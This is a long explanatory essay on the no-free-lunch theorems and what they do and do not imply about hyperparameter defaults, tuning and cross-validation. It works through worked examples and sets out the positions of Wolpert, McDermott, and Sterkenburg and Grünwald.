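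The same argument applies to track records. Wolpert imagines two professors who each recommend a search method for any problem put to them. Professor Smith's methods have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems. One forecaster expects Smith to keep winning, and another expects Jones to start winning. If each problem is an input and the winner is its label, both forecasters are learning algorithms, so they do equally well on average over all target functions. This holds even if Jones always recommends random search.

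Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation tie on average, but they may differ in other ways. The 1995 working paper shows that cross-validation may have better minimax properties, meaning that it may do better when one judges each method by its worst case. In 2020 Wolpert suggested that head-to-head differences, like the one between two search methods with unequal wins and losses, might one day justify cross-validation, but this remains speculation. The working paper also shows that anti-cross-validation is the method to use for one "very natural restriction" of the class of learning algorithms.

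Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, used numerical examples to argue that cross-validation is no exception in practice to the rule that no algorithm suits every prior. Goutte (1997), in *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation*, replied that a stricter use of cross-validation can give the expected results on simple examples. Neither result affects the theorem, because methods that do better or worse on particular examples can still tie over all of them.

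### How the theorem fits with proved error bounds

Learning theory contains many proofs that seem to contradict this, and one applies to the digit network. Suppose the practitioner has trained five networks, one for each learning rate, and the 2,000 held-back images are independent draws from the same source as the images the network will meet later. By a bound that Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive, the network with the best validation score has an expected error at most √(ln 5 / 4,000), or about two percentage points, above that of the best of the five. The expected error of the network with the worst score is likewise within about two points of that of the worst of the five. Both guarantees hold for every target function and require no prior.

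Wolpert accepts such proofs and points to two differences between them and the no-free-lunch theorem. One is that the bounds usually count all inputs, while the theorem counts only unseen ones. The other concerns what each side holds fixed. Write d for the training data, m for the number of examples, f for the target function, Φ for the error on unseen inputs and Φ′ for the error on all inputs. The theorem states that

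E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

for any two algorithms A and B, where E is the expected value under the uniform prior. It takes the data as given and averages over the targets that could have produced them. The bounds concern P(Φ′ | m, A, f) instead. They take the target as given and average over the data sets of size m that one might have drawn. Wolpert calls this "backwards", because the practitioner knows the data and not the target. He acknowledges that the choice is part of an old dispute between Bayesian statisticians and others.

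The digit network shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a trained network has scored 96 per cent on the held-back images. If we first fix a target function under which the network mislabels 90 per cent of all images, hardly any sample of 2,000 images would give it such a misleading score. The bounds express facts of this kind.

We can instead fix the sample and count the target functions that agree with it. For nearly all of them, the network is wrong on about 90 per cent of the unseen images, because there are far more ways to label those images at random than in line with the network's predictions. Under each of these targets, such a misleading sample was very unlikely, but when all targets have equal weight, there are enough of them to outweigh that improbability. Both counts are correct, but getting from "misleading scores are rare" to "this score is probably not misleading" requires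 a prior that gives less weight to the random labellings.

Wolpert argues that a bound that holds for every target cannot show that one algorithm is better on unseen inputs unless one assumes something about the prior. A common reply is that the two error measures almost coincide when the possible inputs vastly outnumber the training examples, but he rejects this inference however large the input space is. In the main 1996 paper he considers an algorithm that makes few mistakes on a large training set and chooses from a limited range of rules, as measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. Without an assumption about the prior, one still cannot conclude that its off-training-set error is probably small. He thinks proofs that seem to establish more without a prior must contain a hidden one, such as a preference for hypotheses with short descriptions.

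Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who defend cross-validation as justified relative to the list of candidates, agree that the theorem and the bounds are consistent but explain why differently. They argue that the difference between seen and unseen inputs cannot be the whole explanation, because the two error measures are often nearly equal. The bounds only compare the chosen candidate with the others on the list. Under the uniform prior, one should expect every candidate to do about as badly as blind guessing, provided the list is short relative to the data. All five digit networks would then have an error of about 90 per cent, and the two-point guarantee would still hold but be worthless.

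## What the theorems do and do not imply about one fixed setting

Suppose someone recommends a learning rate of 0.01 for every image-recognition task. The theorem for learning covers the error that a network trained at that rate makes on unseen images. The theorem for optimisation covers searches of any length, and using a default counts as a search that tries one point and stops. For example, if each of three learning rates either works or fails, there are eight possible functions, and each rate works on exactly four of them.

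### Consequences that all sides accept

No setting beats the others on every possible problem. One setting also cannot tie with another on most problems and win on all the rest, because their averages would then differ. (For learning, this assumes zero-one loss, or another loss that gives every guess the same average.) In the three-rate example, a works and b fails on 100 and 101, and the reverse holds on 010 and 011. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give a sound version for learning: if model A generalises better than model B on one dataset, B works better on some other dataset.

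No method does better than random search on every possible problem. McDermott compares the theorem that shows this to the proof in physics that rules out perpetual motion machines. McDermott thinks that before the theorems, people perhaps commonly believed that a specialised method does best on its own problems and that a "robust" method, such as a genetic algorithm, does better than random search on all problems.

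A setting that gains on some problems must lose by the same total amount on the rest of the space. Wolpert writes that a favourite search method "loses on as many" functions as it wins against random search, if each win or loss is weighted by its size. Suppose there are a million possible problems, and setting A beats setting B by an average of 0.1 on 1,000 of them. A must then lose by a total of 100 on the other 999,000, but the theorem doesn't determine how the losses are spread. A could lose by about 0.0001 on each, or by 0.1 on 1,000 of them and tie on the remaining 998,000. In McDermott's informal picture, which is closer to the second case, some functions contain helpful hints and some contain misleading ones, but by far the most numerous have effectively no structure, and on those the method does about as well as random search.

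The theorems also imply that a claim about the best setting is incomplete unless it specifies the problems. *Benchmarking that Matters* (2025) calls an algorithm's performance "scientifically meaningless" without that information. *From Performance to Understanding* calls the idea of a best algorithm across all possible problems "devoid of meaning", although strictly the answer is that all algorithms tie. One way to complete the claim is to define a good setting relative to an "application-specific distribution" of problems, as *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* does.

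### The best default depends on the mix of problems

Suppose a user meets two kinds of problem. Setting A scores 0.9 on the first kind and 0.6 on the second, and setting B scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the first kind makes up a share p of the problems, the average scores are

A: 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.3p

B: 0.7p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.1p

A has the higher average when 0.4p is greater than 0.2, so A is the better default exactly when the first kind makes up more than half of the problems.

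| Share of the first kind | Average score of A | Average score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Two people can therefore agree on every measured score and still disagree about the better default, because they expect different problems. The threshold is one half only because A's advantage on the first kind of problem, 0.2, equals B's advantage on the second. If B scored 0.65 on the second kind, A would be the better default whenever the first kind made up more than a fifth of the problems.

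The choice also depends on what the user wants from a default. Someone who cares only about the worst score should choose B, whatever the mix of the two kinds, because B's lowest score is 0.7 and A's is 0.6. A user who can tell the two kinds apart in advance doesn't need a single default. If the two kinds are equally common, using A on the first and B on the second raises the average from 0.75 to 0.85.

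Software makers rarely know what mix of tasks their users will have, but they can choose a default that works well on a specified set of tasks. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that defaults from the literature did poorly on their benchmark. They then searched for settings that did well on all its tasks at once, and these scored much better.

A third setting, C, might score 0.9 on the first kind of problem and 0.8 on the second. C is at least as good as A and B on both kinds, so it is the best default for any mix that includes both. This is consistent with the theorems as long as other problems are possible, because C can score worse than A and B on those.

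### The losses need not fall on real applications

An algorithm that does better than others on a set of tests must do worse on average over all problems outside that set. Over all problems, tests included, it ties with them, and the problems outside the tests may include none that anyone wants to solve. Many writers overlook this last point. Charlie Strauss and Vijay Balasubramanian, introducing a reprint of Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper, correctly explain why the algorithm must do worse outside the tests. But they then tell anyone who claims a better algorithm from such tests that "you are actually proving it's worse", although it is worse only on the problems outside them.

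The digit network illustrates such a remainder. Its five learning rates scored 62, 91, 96, 94 and 10 per cent. The smallest set closed under permutation that contains this problem has 120 functions, one for each way of assigning the five scores to the five rates. Each rate gets each score in 24 of them, so every rate averages 70.6 per cent. The rate 0.01 scores 96 per cent on the real problem, so it averages slightly less than 70.6 per cent on the other 119, which include functions where it scores 10 per cent and a rate of 1 scores 96. Those 119 functions are rearranged tables of scores, and the theorem does not connect them with medical scans or street signs.

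McDermott traces the confusion partly to the word "domain". Some papers on the theorems use it for any subset of the possible functions, but most readers take it to mean an area of application, such as planning delivery routes. A method can beat random search on delivery routes and on logic puzzles of the same size, and it could do so in every other application without contradicting the theorem. The compensating losses would then be on functions that belong to no application.

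A set of problems is not necessarily closed in the theorem's sense just because relabelling one of them gives another. McDermott criticises an argument by John Woodward and James Neil about the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. They reasoned that the theorem must hold for this class because relabelling the cities always gives another travelling salesman problem. But the theorem requires reassigning the lengths to different trips, and the result is often not a travelling salesman problem. In the digit example, swapping the names of the digits, so that every 3 counts as a 7 and vice versa, gives a new dataset but leaves the score of each learning rate unchanged, apart from chance variation in training. A collection of such datasets is therefore not a closed set of objective functions.

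### One setting for every problem people meet

The theorems therefore do not rule out a setting that is good on every problem people meet. Shiu Yin Yuen and Xin Zhang, whom McDermott quotes, accept that real problems have exploitable properties but still conclude from the theorem that a black-box method good on all of them is "unlikely" and "probably impossible". McDermott replies that a theorem gives no probabilistic evidence for its conclusion when its assumptions fail. Any reasons to doubt that such a method exists have to come from outside the theorem.

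McDermott himself doubts that one algorithm wins on all real-world problems, and thinks the empirical evidence is "obviously against it". But a setting can be good on every problem without being the best on any of them. In the two-kinds example, B never scores below 0.7, which may be good enough for a default. *Benchmarking that Matters* concludes that the theorems invalidate the search for a single "best" method. This is right for the set of all possible problems, but goes too far for the problems people meet. *What are the no free lunch theorems*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, points out that the problems on which a method does worse may be completely random or designed to trick it.

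Yu-Chi Ho and David Pepyne wrote that one strategy can outperform another only if it is "specialized to the specific problem under consideration". McDermott's counterexample is Onemax, a toy problem in which the score of a string of 0s and 1s is the number of 1s. Hill climbing beats random search on Onemax without being specialised to it. It works because strings that differ in one place have similar scores, and many other problems share this property. Similarly, a learning rate only has to suit something that many tasks have in common.

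### Different winners on different datasets

Researchers often compare several methods, find that different ones do best on different problems, and present this as confirmation of the theorem. Biagio Ciuffo and Vincenzo Punzo, quoted by McDermott, compared algorithms for calibrating traffic simulations in 42 experiments and wrote that the differing results prove "the validity of NFL theorems in our field". Jasper Vrugt and Bruce Robinson presented their results as numerical evidence that nobody can develop a single search algorithm that "will always be superior". *A Taxonomy of Big Data for Optimal Predictive Machine Learning* (2015) likewise uses results on a few datasets to argue that the theorem applies.

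The theorem is proved mathematically, so it needs no experimental confirmation. It also does not imply any particular result on 42 traffic problems. If one algorithm had won all 42 experiments, the theorem would still hold, because that algorithm could lose on other problems. With five learning rates and validation scores in whole percentages from 0 to 100, there are 101⁵ possible objective functions, or about 10.5 billion, and a benchmark samples a tiny and unrepresentative part of them.

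An experiment can illustrate the theorem if it covers a whole closed set, as Sroka's did with all 16 functions on four points. Reliable results on a handful of real datasets instead show directly that none of the methods tested is best on all those datasets, which the theorem could not establish.

### Tuning from scratch

Cruz-Salinas and Gomez Perdomo (2017) use the theorem as a reason for tuning in *Self-adaptation of Genetic Operators Through Genetic Programming Techniques*. They write that because of it "there are no unique parameter values" that perform "equally well for all optimization problems". Read literally, this is true because every learning rate fails on 000 and works on 111, but that has little to do with choosing settings. The theorem compares different methods over the same problems and implies that they all tie.

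On unseen data, tuning also performs the same on average as using a default. Wolpert wrote in a 2002 paper, quoted in Jason Brownlee's online tutorial *No Free Lunch Theorem for Machine Learning*, that choosing among a fixed set of algorithms by cross-validation does no better on average than not doing so. Any argument from the theorem against defaults therefore applies to tuning as well.

Tuning raises the validation score. Trying two of the three learning rates finds one that works on six of the eight functions, while a fixed rate works on four. More distinct trials cannot lower the best score found, whatever the prior. But to expect a gain on new images, the user has to assume something about the problems, and similar assumptions might also support a default.

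Tuning can still be good advice. *Review of Parameter Tuning Methods for Nature-Inspired Algorithms* (2023) reports "no universality in parameter tuning" and observes that, in practice, new problems seem to need further tuning. Brownlee's tutorial also quotes the textbook *Applied Predictive Modeling* (2013), which argues from the theorem that, without substantive information about the problem, "a strong case can be made to try a wide variety of techniques". But that case depends on trusting held-out results, and the theorem does not justify that trust.

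Designers of new search methods make a similar argument. *Sunn Pest Optimization (SPO)*, which presents a method modelled on an insect, claims that the theorem "always legitimizes the development of new metaheuristic algorithms", meaning general-purpose search methods. But under the theorem, a new method has exactly the same average performance as random search, so the theorem is no more a reason to develop one than not to.

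### Comparisons outside the theorems

The theorem for optimisation is often paraphrased as saying that no method can perform best on all problems. McDermott insists on adding "on a fixed search space", because the theorem does not cover comparisons between spaces. Good results on round trips through 20 cities do not imply either good or bad results on trips through 50. Jean-Paul Watson and colleagues found that better-than-random performance on synthetic scheduling problems did not carry over to real ones, and used the theorem to discuss why. McDermott considers this inappropriate because the synthetic and real problems had different sizes. A single large space could be defined to contain both sizes, but the theorem would then constrain only methods designed to run on that space.

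The search theorem concerns a space of hyperparameter settings, and the learning theorem concerns a space of inputs. A small and a large digit network can share the same five learning rates, so their scores are two objective functions on one search space. Two functions rarely form a set closed under permutation, as the search theorem requires, so the theorem does not determine whether the best rate for one network is also best for the other. Changing the image size changes the input space, and the learning theorem does not link errors on one input space to errors on another. Adding a hyperparameter, such as the number of layers, changes the search space.

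The theorems also do not cover running time. If two settings always produce the same predictions but one trains in half the time, the faster one is better on every problem.

Training a neural network is not black-box search either. At each step the method receives both the error and its gradient, which gives the rate of change of the error for every weight. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), correctly describe the theorem as a result about combinatorial optimisation, where the search space is finite. But the theorem does not support their further suggestion, in a paper about methods that use gradients, that specialisation is "the only way that improved performance can be achieved in general".

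A fixed learning rate can be ideal for every problem in one class and fail on another. Suppose a model has one weight w and its error is (w − t)², where t is an unknown target. The gradient is 2(w − t), which reveals both the direction and the distance to t. A learning rate of 1/2 therefore moves the weight from w to w − (w − t) = t in a single step, wherever t is and wherever training starts. If the error is 4(w − t)² instead, the same rate triples the distance to the target at each step, and the ideal rate is 1/8.

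Andrychowicz and colleagues trained one neural network to produce the weight updates for another, a digit classifier with a single layer of 20 units. The learned update rule still beat the standard methods when the classifier had 40 units or two layers, but it failed when they changed the function each unit computes, and neither result follows from the theorem.

Using gradients does not exempt the finished network from the theorem for learning, which applies however the training method finds the weights.

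### Common claims

| Claim | Does it follow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No setting beats the others on every possible problem | Yes | All settings have the same average over all problems |
| A setting that gains on some problems loses as much in total on the rest | Yes, within one space | Otherwise the averages would differ |
| "This is the best setting" is incomplete without a set of problems | Yes | The ranking can change with the mix |
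| A setting that is good for one application must be bad for another | No | The losses may fall on problems that belong to no application |
| No setting can be good on every problem people meet | No | The theorems do not establish that those problems form a closed set |
| Different winners on different datasets confirm the theorem | No | The theorem would hold equally if one method had won throughout |
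| Every new problem needs tuning from scratch | No | Averaged over all target functions, tuning does no better than a default on unseen data |
| A learning rate that suits a small network must fail on a large one | No | Two objective functions rarely form a closed set |
| No learning rate can reduce training error faster than another on average | No | Training with gradients is not black-box search |

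## The view that a choice of settings is justified only by stated assumptions

The theorems allow a setting to be good on every problem people meet, but they give no reason to believe that any particular setting is. Some researchers conclude that anyone who recommends a setting should state the assumptions under which it is good. Wolpert and Macready want the search method itself to incorporate an assumption about which problems are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask only for a reason to think that the range of rules the user gives the learning method contains a good one.

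### Standard settings for genetic algorithms

Genetic algorithms illustrate Wolpert and Macready's warning. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually written as strings of 0s and 1s. In each generation it picks the better candidates as parents, joins pieces of two parents to make new strings (crossover), and flips each digit of the result with a small probability (mutation). The population size, crossover rate and mutation rate are hyperparameters. Once someone has fixed them, the algorithm is a single search method, and the theorem for optimisation applies to it as it does to any other.

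UW-La Crosse's lecture slides *Parameters and Parameter Tuning* (2019) summarize the 1970s and 1980s view of genetic algorithms (GAs) as "GA is a robust method". If that were right, one setting might work well on most problems, and researchers tried to find it. Kenneth De Jong, who began this work in 1975, recommended a mutation rate of 0.001, according to the textbook chapter *Parameter Control*. J. David Schaffer (not the Schaffer of the conservation law) and colleagues recommended 0.005 to 0.01. On strings of 100 digits, a rate of 0.001 flips an average of one digit in every ten new strings, and a rate of 0.01 flips an average of one per string. A later standard set of parameters, from De Jong and William Spears, uses a population of 50 and 1,000 generations.

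Grefenstette (1986), in *Optimization of Control Parameters for Genetic Algorithms*, split the designer's task into choosing a class of algorithms and then tuning its parameters. For the tuning, Grefenstette used a second genetic algorithm, whose candidate solutions were settings for the first. The review *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020) gives the values that came out of this and related work. If the best candidate always survives into the next generation, the population should be 30, the crossover rate 0.95 and the mutation rate 0.01. If it may die out, the population should be 80 and the crossover rate 0.45, with the same mutation rate. (A list of standard settings from Georgia Tech has 0.9 instead of 0.95, and recommends the small population for problems where scoring a candidate is expensive.)

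People still start from these values, and some then abandon them. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) found populations of 50 and 30 too small for its large search spaces. It scaled the population with the size of the problem and used a mutation rate of 0.03, thirty times De Jong's.

Mills, Filliben and Haines (2014) searched more systematically. They worked out the best settings of seven parameters for a classic genetic algorithm and found the results robust over 60 numerical problems. This is much better evidence than a handful of tests, but it supports a claim only about similar problems. Anyone who wants to use the settings on another problem must first say what makes a problem similar to those 60.

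### What Wolpert and Macready ask for

When Wolpert and Macready call results for one parameter setting "of limited utility", they accept that such results describe the problems tested and object only to generalizing them to other problems.

Wolpert says the designer should first specify a prior over problems and a measure of performance, then solve for the method that does best under both. In the example with learning rates a, b and c, the user who expects the middle rate to agree with a neighbour follows this procedure and decides to try the two end rates. Wolpert concedes that designers usually leave the prior implicit and rely on informal arguments.

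Wolpert and Macready argue that if a practitioner knows something about the problems but does not build it into the algorithm, the prior is "effectively uniform", and the practitioner has no formal assurance that the algorithm will work. The user with the belief about the middle rate therefore gains nothing from it by trying a and then b.

They also admit that the procedure is hard to follow, because it is often difficult to write down even a plausible prior, and often difficult to derive the best method from it. They point to a growing body of work that writes priors down using Markov random fields, which build up the probability of a whole objective function from rules about how the scores of neighbouring points are related.

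Some of Wolpert and Macready's advice needs no prior, such as comparing a method with random search on the problem at hand. Suppose that 20 of 100 settings are good. Random search has about a 32 per cent chance of missing all 20 in five distinct trials, and Wolpert and Macready prove that the same share of all deterministic search methods would miss them too. A tuner that has found nothing good after five trials has therefore done worse than about two thirds of those methods, which they call "hardly a stirring endorsement". The comparison measures the tuner's performance only on a problem on which it has already been run.

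A tuner's success so far is not a formal reason to expect more success, even on the same problem. Suppose two tuners have each tried ten settings, and the user must pick one of them to continue. Wolpert and Macready prove that, for any fixed objective function, continuing with the tuner that is behind does as well as continuing with the one that is ahead, on average over all pairs of search methods that could have produced the two records. These pairs include many methods that nobody would write, such as one that searches sensibly for ten trials and then goes badly wrong, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer the tuner that is behind. It does show that an assumption about the problem alone cannot justify choosing the tuner that is ahead. The user also has to assume something about how the two tuners are related to the problem.

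Wolpert applies the same standard to his own methods. He describes search methods that use cross-validation, borrowed from machine learning, to reset one of their hyperparameters, the "temperature" from simulated annealing, based only on points they have already scored. These methods did well in experiments, but he says the experiments do not formally justify them.

### Why it is not enough that real problems have structure

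One objection is that real problems do not follow a uniform prior. Wolpert and Macready agree, and Wolpert writes that the theorems in no sense advocate one. But they argue that knowing only that the prior is not uniform is not enough to identify it, so this knowledge cannot favour any particular method.

In the example with three rates, the user's prior rules out 010 and 101, the two functions on which the middle rate disagrees with both neighbours. Under this prior, trying a and then c beats trying a and then b by 5/6 to 4/6. Swapping the scores of b and c in every function gives a new prior, which rules out 001 and 110, the two functions on which the highest rate disagrees with both of the others. The new prior is as far from uniform as the first, but under it trying a and then b is better, by 5/6 to 4/6. Somebody who knows only that two of the eight functions never occur therefore has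 no reason to prefer either order.

Wolpert's result that all methods perform equally well when averaged over all priors generalizes this point. If E_A(f) is the average performance of method A on function f, and π is a prior, then A's performance under π is Σ_f π(f) E_A(f).

1. Average this over all possible priors, with equal weight. The result is Σ_f π̄(f) E_A(f), where π̄(f) is the average probability that the priors give to f.
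2. No function has a special place among the priors, so π̄(f) is the same for every function. With three rates and eight functions, it is 1/8.
3. The result is therefore A's performance under the uniform prior, which is the same for every method.

Wolpert concluded in 1996 that uniform priors are not a pathological case but "the average case".

Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this inconclusive because the theorem gives equal weight to all priors, and a critic who saw no reason to weight all functions equally will see no reason to weight all priors equally either. Most people would find it easier to believe that neighbouring learning rates behave alike than that the highest rate always agrees with one of the others, but the average gives both beliefs equal weight.

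This objection counts against calling the uniform prior typical. It does not affect the practical point, because the swapped example does not require averaging over priors. Anyone who defends a setting on the grounds that real problems have structure still has to specify that structure.

### A test for explanations

The same reasoning gives a test for explanations of why a method works. An explanation must be wrong or incomplete if it would apply equally well when every objective function or labelling was equally likely, because the method would then do no better than any other. A good explanation has to specify which regularity in the problems the method exploits.

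A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. This is a popular explanation for why neural networks learn well, but it fails because networks can do this however random the labels are. Other methods that do less well on many tasks, such as support vector machines with suitable settings, can do it too.

Explanations of good settings can fail in the same way. For a model with one weight w and error (w − t)², a learning rate of 1/2 reaches the target t in one step. Saying that this rate worked on the last twenty problems only records its success. An explanation would be that the error has the same curvature in all twenty problems, which also predicts that the rate will fail on 4(w − t)², where the curvature is four times as large. The test can show that someone has not offered a regularity, but it cannot identify the right one.

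### Why Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the uniform average

Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that learning needs assumptions, but they think Wolpert looks for them in the wrong place. They argue that weighting all labellings equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the next label is equally likely to be either one however many examples a learner has seen. All algorithms tie under this assumption because none of them can learn. George Boole made a similar point in 1854 when he observed that if every ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, past draws do not affect what to expect from future ones.

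Wolpert argued that users cannot claim a formal justification for their algorithm unless they can show that the true prior suits it. Many critics accepted this burden of proof and replied that the real world's prior is not uniform, a claim they then had to justify. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should instead have asked Wolpert to justify the uniform prior.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also doubt that there is a true prior. If the prior expresses somebody's degrees of belief, a uniform prior needs defending as much as any other, and philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that it is the neutral choice. They read Wolpert as meaning physical chances instead. In that case he has to explain how the universe generates learning problems by chance, and why the chances should be equal.

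Their alternative comes from the philosophy of induction. Hume held that all reasoning from experience rests on the principle that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that although every such inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of every child. Someone who tunes a digit network has to assume something about digit networks, but not about the universe as a whole.

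### Justification relative to a model

The no-free-lunch theorem for learning treats an algorithm as a function of the training data alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call such algorithms data-only and point out that many standard methods need a second input, which they call a model. In Bayesian learning, the model comes with the prior that the user supplies. In empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data, the model is the set of rules to pick from. These methods do nothing until the user supplies a model, so one can ask whether they use a given model well, but it makes little sense to ask whether they are good in themselves.

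For empirical risk minimisation, the answer is that the expected error of the chosen rule is at most √(ln N / 2n) above that of the best rule in the model, where N is the number of rules in the model and n is the number of training examples, drawn independently from one source. A method that picks the rule with the most mistakes on the training examples comes equally close to the worst rule in the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider it "an aberration" to say that the two methods have the same justification.

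They defend cross-validation in the same way. Its second input is the list of candidate algorithms. As with the five digit networks, it performs almost as well as the best on the list, while its opposite performs almost as badly as the worst. One of their examples is choosing k, the number of neighbours that vote on each label in the nearest-neighbour method. Training error cannot guide this choice, because with k = 1 each example is its own nearest neighbour and the error is normally zero. Suppose the user has 10,000 examples, trains on half and validates on the other half. There are then at most 5,000 values of k to compare. Their bound is √(ln m / n), with m candidates and n examples in all, so the chosen k has an expected error within 2.9 percentage points of the best. With a million candidates, the figure would be only 3.7 points.

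They cannot imagine a condition under which anyone could prove an interesting guarantee for the opposite of cross-validation. That remark does not fit easily with Wolpert's 1995 working paper, which favours the opposite of cross-validation for one restricted class of learning algorithms. Tuners still have a reason to keep the best score rather than the worst, however this is resolved. A user who has reason to think that the list contains a good setting also has reason to expect cross-validation to find one nearly as good.

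A critic might say that both methods are still biased, since they assume that the evidence so far is not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this but attribute the bias to the way the problem is set up. The bounds assume that past and future examples are drawn independently from the same source, and under this assumption trusting the evidence is provably the better policy.

### Hyperparameters as a place to enter assumptions

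On this view, choosing hyperparameters is one of the ways in which a user supplies the model. The depth of a decision tree is a clear case. Suppose each input has 40 yes-or-no features. A tree of depth 2 contains three questions and four labels, so there are at most 40³ × 2⁴, or about a million, such trees. With 10,000 training examples, the bound for empirical risk minimisation has these values:

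| Depth of tree | Largest expected gap to the best tree of that depth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 percentage points |
| 8 | 24 percentage points |
| 12 | 95 percentage points |

A user who sets the tree's depth to 2 assumes that a few features nearly determine the label. If that is true, 10,000 examples are enough to find a good tree. A depth of 12 requires a much weaker assumption, but the guarantee is then worthless. The user can also choose the depth by cross-validation, but still makes an assumption in deciding which depths to compare.

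When a software library sets the tree depth to 6 by default, it supplies the second input for the user. The resulting algorithm takes only data, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it in full. The default is fine if 6 suits the task, but the method's guarantee covers only how well it chooses among trees of depth 6, and the user still needs a reason to think that one of them is good.

The learning rate fits the scheme less well. A neural network with a given layout can represent the same rules whatever its learning rate, but the rate affects which of those rules training reaches. No set of rules corresponds to a rate of 0.01 in the way that a set of trees corresponds to a depth of 2. Cross-validation can still choose from a list of learning rates, so the justification applies to the tuner even if it doesn't apply to the training method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that separating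 the method from the model is much more contentious in deep learning, and that researchers still debate why deep networks generalise as well as they do.

### Knowledge in the user and knowledge in the method

McDermott rejects the demand that users know or state the structure of their problems. He argues that an algorithm's performance is the same "no matter what the user knows or states". Many people who cannot describe their objective functions get good results from general-purpose methods, and many designers of successful methods have never described those functions either. He quotes Thomas English's remark that "Hammers contain information about the distribution of nail-driving problems", and also quotes Ilya Loshchilov and Tobias Glasmachers, who say that the idea of black-box optimisation is to perform well "when structure is present but unknown".

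He is right about performance. If the middle rate always agrees with a neighbour, a tuner that tries a and then c performs equally well whether its user believes this, has never thought about it, or chose the order by tossing a coin.

Wolpert and Macready could accept all of this. They hold that unspecified structure does not *justify* a choice of algorithm, but an unjustified choice can still turn out well. They say that years of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced algorithms aligned with an implicit prior that appears difficult to spell out. So both sides agree that a method can contain knowledge no one has stated, but they disagree about whether a user needs more than that.

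A practitioner who has used a setting on hundreds of similar tasks doesn't need a theory of why it works to use it on another. Someone who publishes the setting for others to use on their own tasks has less justification, because a strong record on one kind of task does not show which other kinds the setting will work on. People who found the standard population sizes for genetic algorithms too small learned the limits of that recommendation only when it failed.

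### The regress of hyperparameters

Another objection is that nobody can state every assumption. *Are hyperparameters vibes?* (Formánek, 2025) takes its title from the computer scientist Ben Recht's remark that "hyperparameters are just vibes". Recht's list of a neural network's hyperparameters runs from the number of units in each layer to the random seed and the bugs in the code. Formánek defines a hyperparameter as any choice, explicit or implicit, that someone must make before an algorithm can run.

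By that definition, tuning replaces some hyperparameters with others. Grid search needs a search range and a stopping rule, and both affect the result. If a tuner tries the digit network's learning rates in increasing order and stops at the first score above 90 per cent, it keeps 0.001, which scores 91 per cent. It never tries 0.01, which scores 96 per cent. The range can also affect which of two methods looks better. A rival method that scores 93 per cent at every learning rate beats the digit network if the search runs from 0.0001 to 0.001, but loses to it if the search runs from 0.001 to 0.1.

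Grefenstette's approach has the same difficulty, since the genetic algorithm that did the tuning needed its own population size, crossover rate and mutation rate. Methods that change their parameters during a run have it too. Eiben, Hinterding and Michalewicz, in *Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms*, see potential for such methods to adjust an algorithm to a problem while solving it, but somebody still has to choose a rule for adjusting the mutation rate.

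Formánek connects this with the philosopher Hans Albert's trilemma, which says that every chain of reasons goes on for ever, runs in a circle or stops at a dogma. A practitioner might justify a range of learning rates by tuning the range on other tasks, but then they must choose a range of ranges to search, and that choice needs justifying too. They might trust the range because it has always contained the best rate found, although every earlier search looked only inside it. Or they might use the range everyone else uses.

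McDermott says that general-purpose methods have come to suit real problems through intuition, theory, and trial and error, as researchers keep what seems to work and drop the rest. Formánek is doubtful, because this process is not completely under our control and it seems impossible to argue that it leads to optimal choices. This is a fair objection to calling a customary setting the best one, but McDermott makes the much weaker claim that general-purpose methods could beat random search on the problems people care about.

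The regress is more awkward for those who demand stated assumptions. Fauriat (2026) argues in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that any procedure for deciding whether an analysis rests on the right assumptions has assumptions of its own, so the choice of assumptions always comes before the formal method. Fauriat adds that some assumptions are still demonstrably better than others for some problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also concede the regress, but they expect it to stop being about machine learning after a step or two and become Hume's problem of induction, which nobody expects a theory of tuning to solve.

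For tuning, the assumptions also tend to get weaker from one step to the next. The assumption that some learning rate between 0.0001 and 1 works well is weaker than the assumption that 0.01 does. A longer list of candidates weakens the guarantee for cross-validation only slightly, although each extra candidate requires another training run. Others can also partly check a stated range. If the rate with the best score is at the end of the range, as it is for the digit network in a search from 0.0001 to 0.001, a better rate may well lie outside it.

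## The view that real problems share enough structure to set the theorems aside

Many researchers think that one broad assumption, that the world has some structure, covers nearly all the problems people want to solve, and that it is safe enough for practitioners to stop worrying about the theorems. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on general theories of learning, calls the no-free-lunch result a "myth" with little practical meaning, because "we usually do not care about the maximum of white noise functions". In white noise, the score at one point carries no information about the score at any other, and nearly all the functions the theorem averages over are like this. Hutter considers the assumption of structure as safe as the assumption that logic is good for reasoning about the world.

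The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos takes a similar view of learning. He thinks very general assumptions, such as smoothness, limited complexity, or similar examples having similar labels, are "often enough to do very well". But Schaffer, who proved the conservation law, cited real datasets on which learning algorithms did worse than chance on unseen examples.

McDermott, who quotes both men, adds that general-purpose methods such as hill climbing are already specialised for a large, loosely defined set of problems that cuts across applications. He had never seen a set of real-world objective functions that was closed under permutation, and he puts the burden of proof on those who think the theorem matters in practice.

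### Neighbouring points with similar scores

Real problems often share several properties, any one of which keeps a set of functions from being closed under permutation, so the sharpened theorem does not apply to that set. The simplest on McDermott's list is *locality*, which means that neighbouring points have more similar scores, on average, than points picked at random.

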